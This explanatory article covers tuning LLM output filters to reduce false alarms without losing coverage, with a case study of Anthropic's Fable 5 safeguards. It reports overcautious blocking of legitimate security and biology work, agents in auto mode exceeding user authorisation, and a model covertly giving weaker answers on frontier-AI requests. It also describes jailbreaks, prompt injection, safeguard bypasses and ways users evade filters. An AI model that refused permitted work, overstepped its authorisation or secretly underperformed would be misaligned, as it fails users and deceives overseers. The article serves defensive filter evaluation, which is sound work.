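# Reducing false positives in LLM output filters without losing coverage

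## What output filters do and why most of their alarms can be false

An output filter automatically checks a large language model's output and planned actions, and can stop, change or flag them. Companies use these filters in chatbots, coding assistants and other applications to catch leaked personal data, assistance with weapons or cyberattacks, and actions that an attacker has tricked the model into taking. The filter is separate from the model, so a developer can adjust it without retraining the model.

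Every filter misses some harmful items and flags some harmless ones, which are its false positives. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, false positives can outnumber correct alarms ten to one even when the filter has low error rates. Reducing them is easy if missing more harm is acceptable, but hard if the filter must keep its coverage, which is the share of harmful items it catches.

### From score to action

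Suppose a bank's chatbot has written a reply that contains a long number. A detector reads the reply and returns a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how likely the number is to be somebody's account number. Ordinary software then compares the score with a threshold. The customer sees the reply if the score is below the threshold, and a higher score triggers some action.

The service described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* supplies only the first of these parts, a score for each check. The developer picks the threshold and decides whether to block the text, redact the sensitive part, show a warning, try again or send the case to a person. NVIDIA's guardrail toolkit lets developers choose whether the same finding leads to a refusal or to masking, and NVIDIA's *Presidio Integration* gives a default threshold of 0.2, which developers can raise to get fewer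 false positives. Microsoft lets developers of model applications attach a note to flagged content and deliver it anyway.

A newer action is the fallback, in which a less capable model answers the flagged request. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback in which Claude Opus 5 answers biology questions flagged by the classifier on Claude Fable 5. Opus 5 has less knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

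Some products show a label instead of the number, and the labels can mislead. On Microsoft's scale, "low" is the setting that flags the most, because it flags content of low severity and everything worse. A developer who chooses it for light filtering will get the strictest filtering instead. This labeling convention is common, according to Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?*, a 2025 comparison of three cloud platforms by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks.

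### Kinds of detector

The detector that needs the least compute is a pattern, such as a rule that matches any string shaped like an email address. Patterns work well on personally identifiable information (PII) with a fixed form but badly on names, since "Jordan" may be a customer, a country or a brand of shoe. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) therefore uses rules to find phone and card numbers, and a small trained model to find names and addresses.

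That small model is an encoder, a classifier that reads the text once and assigns labels without generating any text. One version took 0.019 seconds per request on a single data-centre chip, while WildGuard, a moderation model about fifty times its size, took 0.744 seconds. Larger models were still better at handling several languages and at judging model responses. Being weaker at judging responses is a real drawback for an output filter.

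A developer can also use a language model as a judge by giving it a written policy and the text, then asking for a verdict. The model normally answers with a word, so the developer has to derive a score. *TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters for Taiwanese usage, uses the probability that the model assigns to the first token (word or word-piece) of its verdict as the score.

A probe is a very small classifier that reads the guarded model's activations, the internal numbers that the model computes as it processes each token. Because the model has already computed them, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a mid-sized open model takes roughly 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running even a small separate model as the classifier. Google has put probes into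 its production Gemini deployments, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026). Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, because nobody else can see the activations.

No type of detector performs best on every test. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe to detect users who were getting hacking help from Reflection AI's Beam model. They set every detector's threshold so that it flagged at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. The probe then caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in a separate test set, compared with 72.7% for Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model acting as judge. But on 3,217 harmless coding sessions from another source, the probe flagged 0.56% and Kimi K3 only 0.03%. Their tasks on those sessions differed slightly, since the probe scored every token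 and Kimi K3 scored whole sessions. The probe had also been trained for this purpose on a million labelled passages, whereas Kimi K3 was only given a prompt.

PII checks often run on the model's output, where a leak would happen, though NVIDIA's toolkit can also run them on the user's message and on documents the application retrieves. A prompt injection is text planted in material a model reads, meant to make the model follow someone else's instructions. Checks for it mostly run on the input. Microsoft scans for it in what the user types and in what a tool returns, such as a web page or email an agent has opened. Microsoft's agent guardrails can also check a tool call, the action the agent proposes, before it happens. Injection checks therefore seldom scan the model's prose, but they have a score, threshold and action like any other filter, and developers tune them in the same way.

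### The two errors, and a million outputs

A filter's false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Its coverage, called recall in the technical literature, is the share of harmful items that it catches. A given threshold fixes both, and the pair is the filter's operating point. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, which is the share a person reviewing the alarms would see. It depends on both the operating point and the base rate, the share of all traffic that is harmful.

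Suppose an application produces 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its filter has 95% coverage and a 1% false-positive rate. These figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

The filter raises 10,940 alarms and 950 of them are right, so its precision is 8.7%. More than nine alarms in ten are false. In general, writing *b* for the base rate, *c* for coverage and *f* for the false-positive rate:

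precision = *bc* / (*bc* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

When *b* is tiny, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Perfect coverage would raise precision in the example only from 8.7% to 9.1%, while halving the false-positive rate would raise it to 16%. For half the alarms to be true, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.095%, which is roughly the base rate. As a rule of thumb, any filter with high coverage needs a false-positive rate about equal to the base rate for half its alarms to be true.

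Accuracy, the share of all items that the filter classifies correctly, is useless here because a filter that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate, while the one in the table is 99.0% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) also warns that when harmless records dominate, correct negatives can keep accuracy high while the predictor misses much of the risk.

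Computer security researchers met this problem decades ago. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) describes a small hypothetical network that logs a million records a day, about twenty of which come from real intrusions. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms would be real. Detectors for language models face the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) reports that one detector raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases were attacks.

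A vendor's precision figure therefore means little outside the data that produced it. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) correctly states that precision does not carry over from one pool of data to another. It also states that coverage and the false-positive rate do carry over, but this holds only if the harmless items in the two pools are alike, and often they are not. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced Anthropic's filters against weapons-related content, the false-positive rate was 1.5% on the chemistry questions of a standard exam-style benchmark and 26% on a much harder set. A filter that does well in tests on everyday chat may therefore be close to unusable in a chemistry department.

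The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is counted per output or per conversation. If a filter with a 1% false-positive rate per output checks twenty harmless outputs in one conversation, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18%. Alfano and colleagues set their thresholds by session because one false flag can interrupt a harmless session.

All of these rates come from samples, so each has a confidence interval, the range of true values that are plausible given the sample. In the coding sessions that Alfano and colleagues used, one judge raised no false alarms in 3,217 tries at the stricter of their two settings. The 95% interval still extends to 0.12%, which would mean about 1,200 false alarms a day at a million outputs a day. Coverage is usually harder to measure precisely because harmful examples are scarce. A filter that catches 95 of 100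 test cases has a 95% interval from about 89% to 98%. In the running example, that means between 22 and 112 missed items a day.

### What the false alarms cost

Whether 8.7% precision is tolerable depends on what the system does after each of the 9,990 false alarms. Nobody will notice a second automated check that takes a fraction of a second, but if the system blocks every flagged answer, nearly ten thousand harmless answers fail to arrive every day. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which works through a very similar example, observes that more false alarms can be justified when an alarm prompts a callback before a large money transfer than when it blocks a routine call.

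Anthropic's biology filter shows how false positives can disrupt legitimate work. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would produce many false positives. People who asked about symptoms or lab results could be switched to a weaker model. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text that the user never typed can trigger them. In the apps, the conversation then stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and for some categories Anthropic charges for the refused request. An injection check in front of the model can be even more disruptive. Shire and Kim (2026) point out in *PIDS-Bench* that a person can sometimes recover from a model's own refusal by rephrasing,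 whereas an input blocked by such a check never reaches the model.

The developer pays too. *TWGuard* reports from field deployments that false positives raised maintenance costs as well as annoying users.

Axelsson concluded from studies of operators in power stations, mills and ships that most would have lost faith in a device by the time half its alarms were false, though he admitted that nobody had run the experiment in computer security. The filter in the example is far past that point, with 91% of its alarms false. According to UT Austin's lecture *Intrusion Detection*, the expected result is that people disable the system or ignore it. Users of language models can also get around the filter by switching to an unfiltered tool or, in a coding agent such as Claude Code, by writing broad rules that approve whole classes of action in advance.

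In this way, false alarms cause harmful outputs to be missed. Suppose they drive a tenth of the million outputs onto a route with no filter, where harm is as common as anywhere else. Misses rise from 50 a day to 145, and real coverage falls from 95% to 85.5%. Tests of the filter itself would not detect the change. Harm is probably more common on the unfiltered route, because people who mean harm have the most reason to look for it.

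### Moving the threshold or improving the detector

The quickest way to cut false alarms is to raise the threshold, but the filter then misses more harmful requests. Alfano and colleagues showed this in another test, using 1,000 harmful requests about cyberattacks and 750 harmless ones about security. At a high threshold, Kimi K3 caught 576 of the harmful requests and flagged 1 of the harmless ones. At a lower threshold, the same detector caught 755 and flagged 22. Moving the threshold across its full range traces a curve of such operating points, along which reducing one kind of error increases the other.

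A better detector has a better curve. Unit 42's comparison makes this visible, although it dates from before March 2025 and the platforms have surely changed. The researchers put the same underlying model behind three vendors' filters, turned every setting to its strictest, and tried 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. These are the results for the filters that read incoming prompts:

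| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked | Jailbreaks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 53% |
| 2 | 0.6% | 91% |
| 3 | 13.1% | 92% |

Platforms 1 and 3 look like a plain trade, few false alarms against high coverage. Platform 2 breaks the pattern. It blocked 112 jailbreaks to Platform 3's 114, a difference well within chance, with about a twentieth of the false alarms. Most of Platform 3's errors were mathematics questions, which no sensible threshold should have to sacrifice. (The filters on the models' responses hardly fired at all. In many cases the model had already refused by itself, which left them nothing to catch.)

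The same vendor can make this kind of gain over time. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt Anthropic's weapons filter to read each response together with its prompt, and combined a probe with a separate classifier. The share of production traffic refused fell from 0.073% to 0.050%. Serious vulnerabilities found by red-teamers, people paid to try to defeat the filter, fell from 0.0187 to 0.005 per thousand attempts. The second rate rests on one discovery in about 198,000 attempts, so its exact size is very uncertain, and the refusal rate includes correct refusals as well as mistaken ones. Still, both rates fell, which would not be expected from a change of threshold alone. *Constitutional Classifiers* provides supporting evidence, since its larger classifiers generally gave fewer false positives on chemistry questions at the same level of robustness.

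A drop in false alarms, reported alone, does not show which of these things has happened. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that it had rewritten the rules behind Fable 5's biology classifier and retrained it, and that biology fallbacks had fallen by about 85% in its tests. The company credited the new classifier's better ability to tell harmless questions from dual-use ones, which could help either a researcher or a weapon-builder. It also said it had verified that the new version still generally fired on harmful content. Some of the drop may come from better detection and some from a boundary that lets more through, but people outside the company can't tell how much came from each because Anthropic gave no miss rate for either version.

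## Deciding what the filter must still catch

A team can avoid this uncertainty about its own filter by deciding, before changing anything, how much harm the filter must still catch. A coverage floor is the lowest coverage the team will accept for one kind of harm.

The team should set the floor for what the filter must catch before it reads any complaints, because many users complain when a filter blocks a harmless question, but those who get help building malware don't report it. Within two days of Fable 5's launch in June 2026, cnBeta's *网络安全研究人员质疑Anthropic Fable安全护栏过于严格* (2026), a Chinese-language news report, listed security researchers who could not get the model to read a blog post or review code. A team that starts from such a list will be tempted to choose whatever floor its favourite fix already meets.

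### One floor for each kind of harm

In the running example, the filter catches 950 of 1,000 harmful outputs a day. Suppose 980 of the 1,000 are leaked phone numbers and 20 are weapons instructions, and the filter catches 95% of each (931 and 19). The team then retunes the filter, and it catches 940 phone numbers and 10 weapons instructions. Overall coverage is still 95%, but the filter now misses ten weapons instructions a day instead of one.

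A real filter's coverage can vary widely between kinds of unwanted action. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak private data and 17% of 52 real actions where the agent exceeded what the user had authorised. Pooling the two sets would have given a miss rate of about 6.3%, which is a very poor guide to how often the classifier missed the real actions.

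The gravest harms can also do better than the average. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, had Claude judge each conversation right after replying. At a 1% false-positive rate it flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as potentially harmful, but 94% of the high-priority ones. A team that tracked only the first figure could raise it while the second fell. (Harm that both classifiers overlooked appears in neither.)

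### Writing the floor down

For the bank's chatbot, the record might look like this, with invented figures:

| Kind of harm | What counts | Wrong blocks as bad as one miss | Floor | Who may lower it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment triggered by planted text | Any transfer the customer did not ask for | 10,000 | 99% | Risk committee |
| Another customer's data | A full account number, or a name with a balance | 500 | 97% | Head of privacy |
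| Customer's own data shown in full | The customer's own card number, unmasked | 5 | 80% | Product manager |

To fill in the third column, the team has to decide how many annoyed customers would be as bad as one leak. The same ratio later helps set the threshold. A severity scale with concrete examples makes the decision easier. On the scale in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a live database scores 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scores 10.

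Definitions take the most work. Anthropic published these categories for Fable 5's cybersecurity filter:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, other malware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (breaking into a system to test it), writing exploits | Block until the company can better control who has access |
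| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, patching, log analysis, security training | Allow |

The prohibited uses help attackers far more than defenders. The list also includes topics outside the filter's scope, such as game cheating and web scraping, so that labellers don't count them as misses.

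Definitions of what the filter must catch go out of date. Anthropic's draft scale for grading jailbreaks gives the hypothetical example of someone tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, in December 2021, when no other tool could find it. The same answer would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. A team therefore needs to record when it wrote its definitions and review them.

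The coverage floor also needs a rule about who may change it. The draft scale lets reviewers use their judgement to raise a jailbreak's calculated severity, but never to lower it. Similarly, anyone on the team could raise the floor, but only a named person who isn't responsible for the number of complaints could lower it.

### Hard denies

Some categories should have no exceptions. Claude Code's auto mode calls its rules for these "hard denies", and the built-in one covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. An exception or a specific request from the user can override a "soft deny". For example, "force-push this branch" authorises the agent to overwrite the branch's history, but "clean up the repo" is not specific enough. No request overrides a hard deny, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

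The settings also limit who can loosen the rules. The classifier ignores auto-mode rules stored in a project's folder, because anyone who could add files there could also add exceptions. Developers cannot delete their company's centrally managed rules, but they can add an exception that overrides one of its soft denies. To block an action regardless of the classifier's output, the company can use a central permission rule, which takes effect before the classifier runs.

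An administrator who tries to add a protection to the filter can accidentally weaken it. If their new list of hard denies omits the entry "$defaults", it replaces the old list and removes the built-in rule against sending data outside.

A hard deny removes exceptions, but the classifier can still fail to recognise the action, so the category needs a coverage floor as well.

### Four test sets

Before tuning the filter, the team needs a sample of ordinary traffic, a set of harmless items that look harmful, a set of known harmful items, and a set of attacks that nobody working on the filter has seen.

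Running the filter on ordinary traffic gives an estimate of how often users will see false alarms. Anthropic tested auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its own employees' sessions, and the complete filter blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. Employees of an AI company may work differently from its customers, so other companies should sample their own traffic.

Harmless exchanges that resemble harmful ones cause many of the false alarms, but they are too rare in ordinary traffic to measure well. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 describes two ways of collecting them. The company sampled cybersecurity traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive sessions. It also collected requests to find vulnerabilities and separated those involving source code from those involving compiled programs. Defenders do most of the searching in source code,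 while attackers more often search compiled programs because they lack the source. A filter that reacts only to the topic will treat both groups of requests alike.

Real harmful items are scarce. Auto mode's set had only 52 because the agent had to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone had to notice it. With so few, the 95% interval around the 17% miss rate runs from about 9% to 30%, too wide to show whether the filter catches at least 85% of harmful items. Synthetic items are easy to make in bulk but may not resemble what happens in practice.

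The way a team finds its harmful items can also make the filter look better than it is. Anthropic took its vulnerability requests from traffic that its monitoring probes had flagged, so the set excludes any request the probes missed. Items can also be too easy to reveal a change in the filter. Fable 5.1's filter scored 100% on Anthropic's main set of harmful cybersecurity requests, pooled across categories. That score rules out a weak category in that set, but with items that easy, the score may not drop until someone has loosened the filter a long way.

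For the held-out attacks, Anthropic brought in Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, which inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. Apollo shared some successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened auto mode against them, and Apollo tested it again on attacks that Anthropic never saw. The new version caught about half of the unseen attacks that the old version had missed, which suggests that the changes helped against more than the shared examples. It also missed about 2% of the unseen attacks that the old version had caught, a loss the team can see only by comparing results attack by attack. Across shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

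A held-out set must also include attacks that would succeed without the filter. In another test that Anthropic commissioned, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models running in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded, on average, against its latest models without auto mode, so the result mostly reflects the models' own resistance and is weak evidence of the filter's coverage.

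### Labels and disagreements

Somebody has to label each item harmful or harmless. For each of the 52 real actions, either an employee had refused it at the time or someone had flagged it afterwards. For larger sets, Anthropic uses a language model as the judge. This is cheap, but a judge that overlooks the same kinds of harm as the filter will label those items harmless, and the results won't show the misses. People should check a sample of the judge's labels, including some items it labeled harmless.

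Labellers often disagree because they are answering different questions. In most of auto mode's misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous step but wrongly classed it as approved by the user. Two labellers can likewise agree that a step is dangerous but disagree about whether the user approved it. When Anthropic later graded flagged sessions, it scored the severity of the harm separately from how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Separate scores show a team whether its labellers disagree about the danger or the permission.

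A subject expert can settle many disputes, and the team should add each ruling to the written definition so that labellers don't repeat the argument. Other disputes can't be settled from the text alone. For example, a request to break into a server reads the same whether it comes from a hired tester or a thief. The definition has to state what to assume when nobody knows who is asking, and for Fable 5 Anthropic chose to block such requests.

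The team should count disputed items when measuring coverage, because the items labellers disagree on are usually the hard ones. Suppose the labellers agree that 100 items are harmful, of which the filter catches 95, and disagree on another 20, of which it catches 8. Coverage is 95% without the disputed items and 86% if all of them count as harmful. The team should report both figures and, for the most serious categories, require the lower one to meet the minimum coverage.

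### The safety margin

Anthropic also blocks some requests that it expects to be harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls these requests the safety margin. A request has to look very clearly safe to get through. The margin includes much of the low-risk dual-use category and some benign work. Anthropic can adjust the margin's width, and made it much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

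A wide margin stops harmful requests even when the classifier misjudges them as slightly safer than they are. It also limits the damage from small jailbreaks. Many of these unlock one narrow behaviour, and if that behaviour lies inside the margin, it was probably harmless anyway. Anthropic treats such cases as minor. It is most concerned about jailbreaks that unlock truly harmful behaviour, especially "universal" ones that unlock a wide range of it.

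Narrowing the margin releases requests the team already considers probably harmless, and coverage of the known harmful items may barely change. But a jailbreak that the margin used to stop may now get further, so the team should rerun the held-out attacks as well as the known harmful items.

Loosening the core is different because it lets through requests that the team has defined as harmful. Only someone with the authority to change the floor can make that decision. Blocking those requests was not a false positive, so complaints about false positives can't justify the change alone, however many there are.

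With Fable 5.1, Anthropic now lets all its users look for vulnerabilities in source code, while Fable 5's list had put finding flaws that other models would miss in the high-risk category. At least part of the change therefore looks like a new definition of what the filter must catch rather than an improvement in its accuracy. Some of the newly allowed requests would count as misses under the old labels but are correct under the new ones, so a team that changes a definition has to relabel its test sets before it compares versions.

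### Fable 5 in June and July 2026

Anthropic launched Fable 5 on June 9 with the wide margin. It said in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model quickly, and that they triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Flagged requests went to Claude Opus 4.8, and the user saw a notice.

Security researchers objected at once. One of them, Matt Suiche, said, according to cnBeta, that a request to write secure code could trigger the filter, as though it reacted to keywords. But he thought it was better to start strict and loosen the filter later than to start too loose.

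On June 12 the US government put export controls on Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed its safeguards. The researchers had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access only to borderline, defensive work. In its tests, weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities and produce the same demonstration. Finding the vulnerabilities fits the low-risk category. The demonstration is harder to classify, because the list Anthropic published soon afterwards includes exploit development among the high-risk uses the company intends to block.

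Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, working with the government. It blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The 99% figure measures coverage of only one known technique. Anthropic gave no figure for the extra false alarms, so outsiders cannot work out how many came with the added coverage. If the company's account is right, programmers faced more false alarms so that the filter could catch more requests that carried little danger. The change also closed a known gap and let the company put its model back on sale. The return to sale had more to do with the government's tolerance for jailbreaks than with the company's own categories.

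In September, Anthropic said that Fable 5.1 produced fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch but was still more likely to trigger filters than Opus 5. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. That drop may reflect newly permitted searches of source code as well as corrected mistakes. The August biology update had already narrowed the other main filter. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) kept the same division between a safeguarded model for everyone and Mythos for organisations that apply for access.

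### Hidden safeguards

Fable 5 also launched with a filter that users could not see. It covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building training infrastructure. The model would deliberately answer these requests less effectively without telling the user, as Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, the company added the filter because it worried about speeding up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards.

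Anthropic's case for secrecy was partly about false positives. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which the company argued that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it, and that making it robust takes time. A hidden safeguard, it said, can have a narrower target and "very few false positives". This reasoning is sound up to a point. An attacker who sees every block can adjust the request and try again, and Anthropic's own robustness test gives an automated attacker this feedback on up to 400 calls. A visible filter therefore needs a wider margin than a hidden one, at least until attackers learn to recognise the hidden filter's weakened answers.

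Critics answered that nobody could trust a tool that might be secretly restricted. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called the covert restriction "appalling". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. Others objected to the restriction even if it was disclosed. Jeremy Howard of Fast AI said it would concentrate power in the leading laboratory. Willison welcomed the end of the secrecy but wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

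Secrecy also makes false positives harder to measure. At a million outputs a day, weakening 0.03% of them affects 300 answers. A person who gets a weakened answer by mistake cannot tell it from an ordinary poor one, so has no reason to complain or switch models. The company's own labels are then the only evidence that there are very few false positives.

Anthropic apologised within two days of the launch, said it had made "the wrong tradeoff", and began visibly sending flagged requests to Opus 4.8. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

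## Running the filter in shadow mode

A test set contains only the examples a team thought to collect. To find out how a filter would affect real users, the team can run it in shadow mode, where it scores live traffic and records what it would have blocked, but blocks nothing. The bank's developers might discover this way that their account-number check would stop every reply containing a mortgage reference.

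Shadow mode measures false alarms well but coverage poorly, because the team sees only the items the filter flagged, not the harmful ones it let through.

### New filters, replacements and old logs

If the application has no filter yet, the new one runs alone and all traffic continues as before. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Uber uses to keep customer-facing agents to their purpose. It checks messages against descriptions of what to allow and what to block. A language model drafts the allowed list from the agent's code, and in shadow mode Uber adds legitimate requests that the draft missed. Someone has to judge which requests are legitimate, because attackers use the product during the shadow period too.

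If a filter is already blocking, it is safer to run a candidate beside it, because users keep the protection they had. Microsoft's *Learn about data loss prevention simulation mode* gives the example of a credit-card policy that raises too many false alarms. The administrator copies the policy, changes the copy and runs it in simulation while the original stays in force. If the results are good, the administrator turns the original off and enforces the copy.

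It also saves labelling. Where the two filters agree, swapping them changes nothing, so people need to read only the disagreements. Suppose the filter in the running example has a candidate replacement, and one day's traffic splits like this:

| | Flagged | Harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both filters | 6,000 | 930 | 5,070 |
| Old filter only | 4,940 | 20 | 4,920 |
| Candidate only | 400 | 8 | 392 |

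The candidate would cut false alarms from 9,990 to 5,462 a day. It would also miss 20 harmful items that the old filter catches and catch 8 that the old filter misses, a net loss of 12. The team can measure these changes without knowing how much harm both filters miss. But without labels, all 4,940 items that the old filter flags and the candidate would release look like corrected mistakes, and a random sample of 400 would contain only about one or two of the 20 harmful ones. For the most serious kinds of harm, people should read every item that the candidate would release.

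An old filter that checks prompts can leave gaps in this comparison. When it blocks a prompt, the model generates no reply, so a candidate filter that checks replies has nothing to score.

The team can also replay old logs through the candidate. A replay takes hours instead of weeks, exposes nobody to harm and lets the team compare a dozen versions on the same traffic. But if the company masked account numbers before storing the text, a PII filter will have none to flag. Old logs also contain the previous model's writing and requests from earlier users. A team that keeps adjusting a filter against the same logs will overfit it to them. A replay is a good way to discard bad candidates, but any that pass still need a live run.

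### Shadow settings in commercial products

Amazon calls Bedrock's version of shadow mode "detect mode". The developer sets a filter's action to NONE, and Bedrock returns a trace, a record of what the filter found, without changing the text. In the example from AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, a violence filter at HIGH strength detects something with LOW confidence, which at that strength would have been enough to block the text. A developer who thinks this is too strict can lower the strength to MEDIUM or LOW, try again, and set the action to BLOCK once the results look right.

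Google's Model Armor has two modes, "Inspect only" and "Inspect and block". Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* recommends starting with "Inspect only", but warns that it produces no useful information unless the developer also turns on Google's logging service. Developers have to choose this mode explicitly, because a template with no enforcement type blocks, according to Google Cloud's *Model Armor v1 API*. If a developer calls the service directly through its REST interface, however, Google Cloud says that Model Armor only detects by default, so the application has to act on the result to stop a harmful reply.

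Microsoft's Foundry platform offers "Annotate" and "Annotate and block", but annotation alone is not available for agents. It is also restricted for plain models, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, which covers the older version of the portal. Any customer can run the checks for jailbreaks, prompt injection and copyrighted material without blocking. For violence, hate, sexual content and self-harm, only customers Microsoft has approved can do so, and Microsoft was not accepting new customers into the group that may apply for approval.

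Microsoft's filter partly gets around this by returning the severity of each reply, even when it is too low to block. A team that blocks at medium severity can count the low-severity replies to see how many more a stricter setting would block.

Microsoft's default policy for personal data in Microsoft 365 Copilot prompts starts in simulation, which is a form of shadow mode. It records events and can alert an administrator, but it blocks nothing until someone switches it out of simulation. A company that sees the policy in its list could wrongly assume that it is already protected.

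### What to record

A useful record lets the team work out later why the filter fired, and what a different threshold would have done. For the bank's chatbot, one record might contain:

| Field | Example | Why the team needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.83 | To try other thresholds without a new run |
| Rule or category | Account number, pattern 4 | To group false alarms by cause |
| Context | Web chat, mortgage question, English | To find products or users with unusual rates |
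| Conversation and position | Conversation 5512, reply 6 | To count affected people, not just replies |
| Versions | Model, prompt, filter, policy | To separate results from before and after a change |
| Would-be action | Block | To compare with what really happened |
| Actual action | None | To confirm that the filter was in shadow |

The team should log a score for every item, including those far below the threshold. If it logs only flagged items, it can simulate a looser filter but not a stricter one, and it won't have the total number of items needed to calculate rates. It can store the text for just a sample of items.

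A model update halfway through a run splits it into two shorter runs, so it matters which versions were in use. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, recommends recording the versions of the model, prompt, tool software and policy. For agents, it also recommends recording the tools called, their arguments and the results of permission checks. The settings page is not reliable evidence of which version ran. The company gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) reports the saved version of a policy separately from the enforced one, so that administrators can see when a change has taken effect.

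A team also needs to know which text the filter reads. Bedrock's PII filter does not check what an agent passes to a tool, according to AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. If an agent uses a tool to write a customer's email address into a file, the trace shows no detection.

### Labelling the would-be blocks

In the running example, the filter would flag 10,940 outputs a day, which is too many to read. A random sample of 400 is enough to start with. If labellers find 35 of them harmful, precision is about 9%, with a 95% interval from 6% to 12%.

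That interval is wide, but the estimate of the false-positive rate is much tighter. Since nearly all traffic is harmless,

false-positive rate ≈ share of traffic flagged × (1 − precision)

The filter flags 1.094% of traffic, so the estimated false-positive rate is 1.0%, with an interval of only 0.96% to 1.02%. When most alarms are false, even a rough estimate of precision is enough to estimate the false-positive rate closely. This estimate doesn't measure coverage, because the 50 harmful items that the filter missed are not among the 10,940 it flagged.

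One automated job that produces the same harmless invoice three thousand times will fill a quarter of a purely random sample. To prevent this, the team should group near-identical items, then draw from each rule, product and language separately and weight the results by how common each group is. The team should also hide the filter's score from the labellers, who might otherwise defer to it. Mixing in some unflagged items keeps labellers from assuming that everything they see is suspicious. A much larger sample of unflagged items is one way to estimate what the filter misses.

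### How long to run

A busy product can collect enough items in a day, but a single day misses most of the variation in traffic. The bank's customers ask different questions at the weekend, on payday and when tax forms are due. Microsoft's simulations can run for up to 15 days, so one that starts on the second of the month ends well before the monthly statements go out.

Rare kinds of requests need a longer shadow test, and the team can estimate its length from how often it expects those requests. If the bank gets ten questions a day about inherited accounts and wants 200 of them, it needs to run the test for about three weeks. If that is too long, it can write test examples for the rare cases and run the shadow test for the common ones.

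### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic tested its rebuilt weapons filter in shadow mode on Claude Sonnet 4.5's production traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026. Cunningham and colleagues report that the filter's probe, which reads every exchange, sent about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and that the full system flagged 0.05%. If the probe had blocked everything it passed on, it would have stopped about 110 times as many exchanges as the full system flagged.

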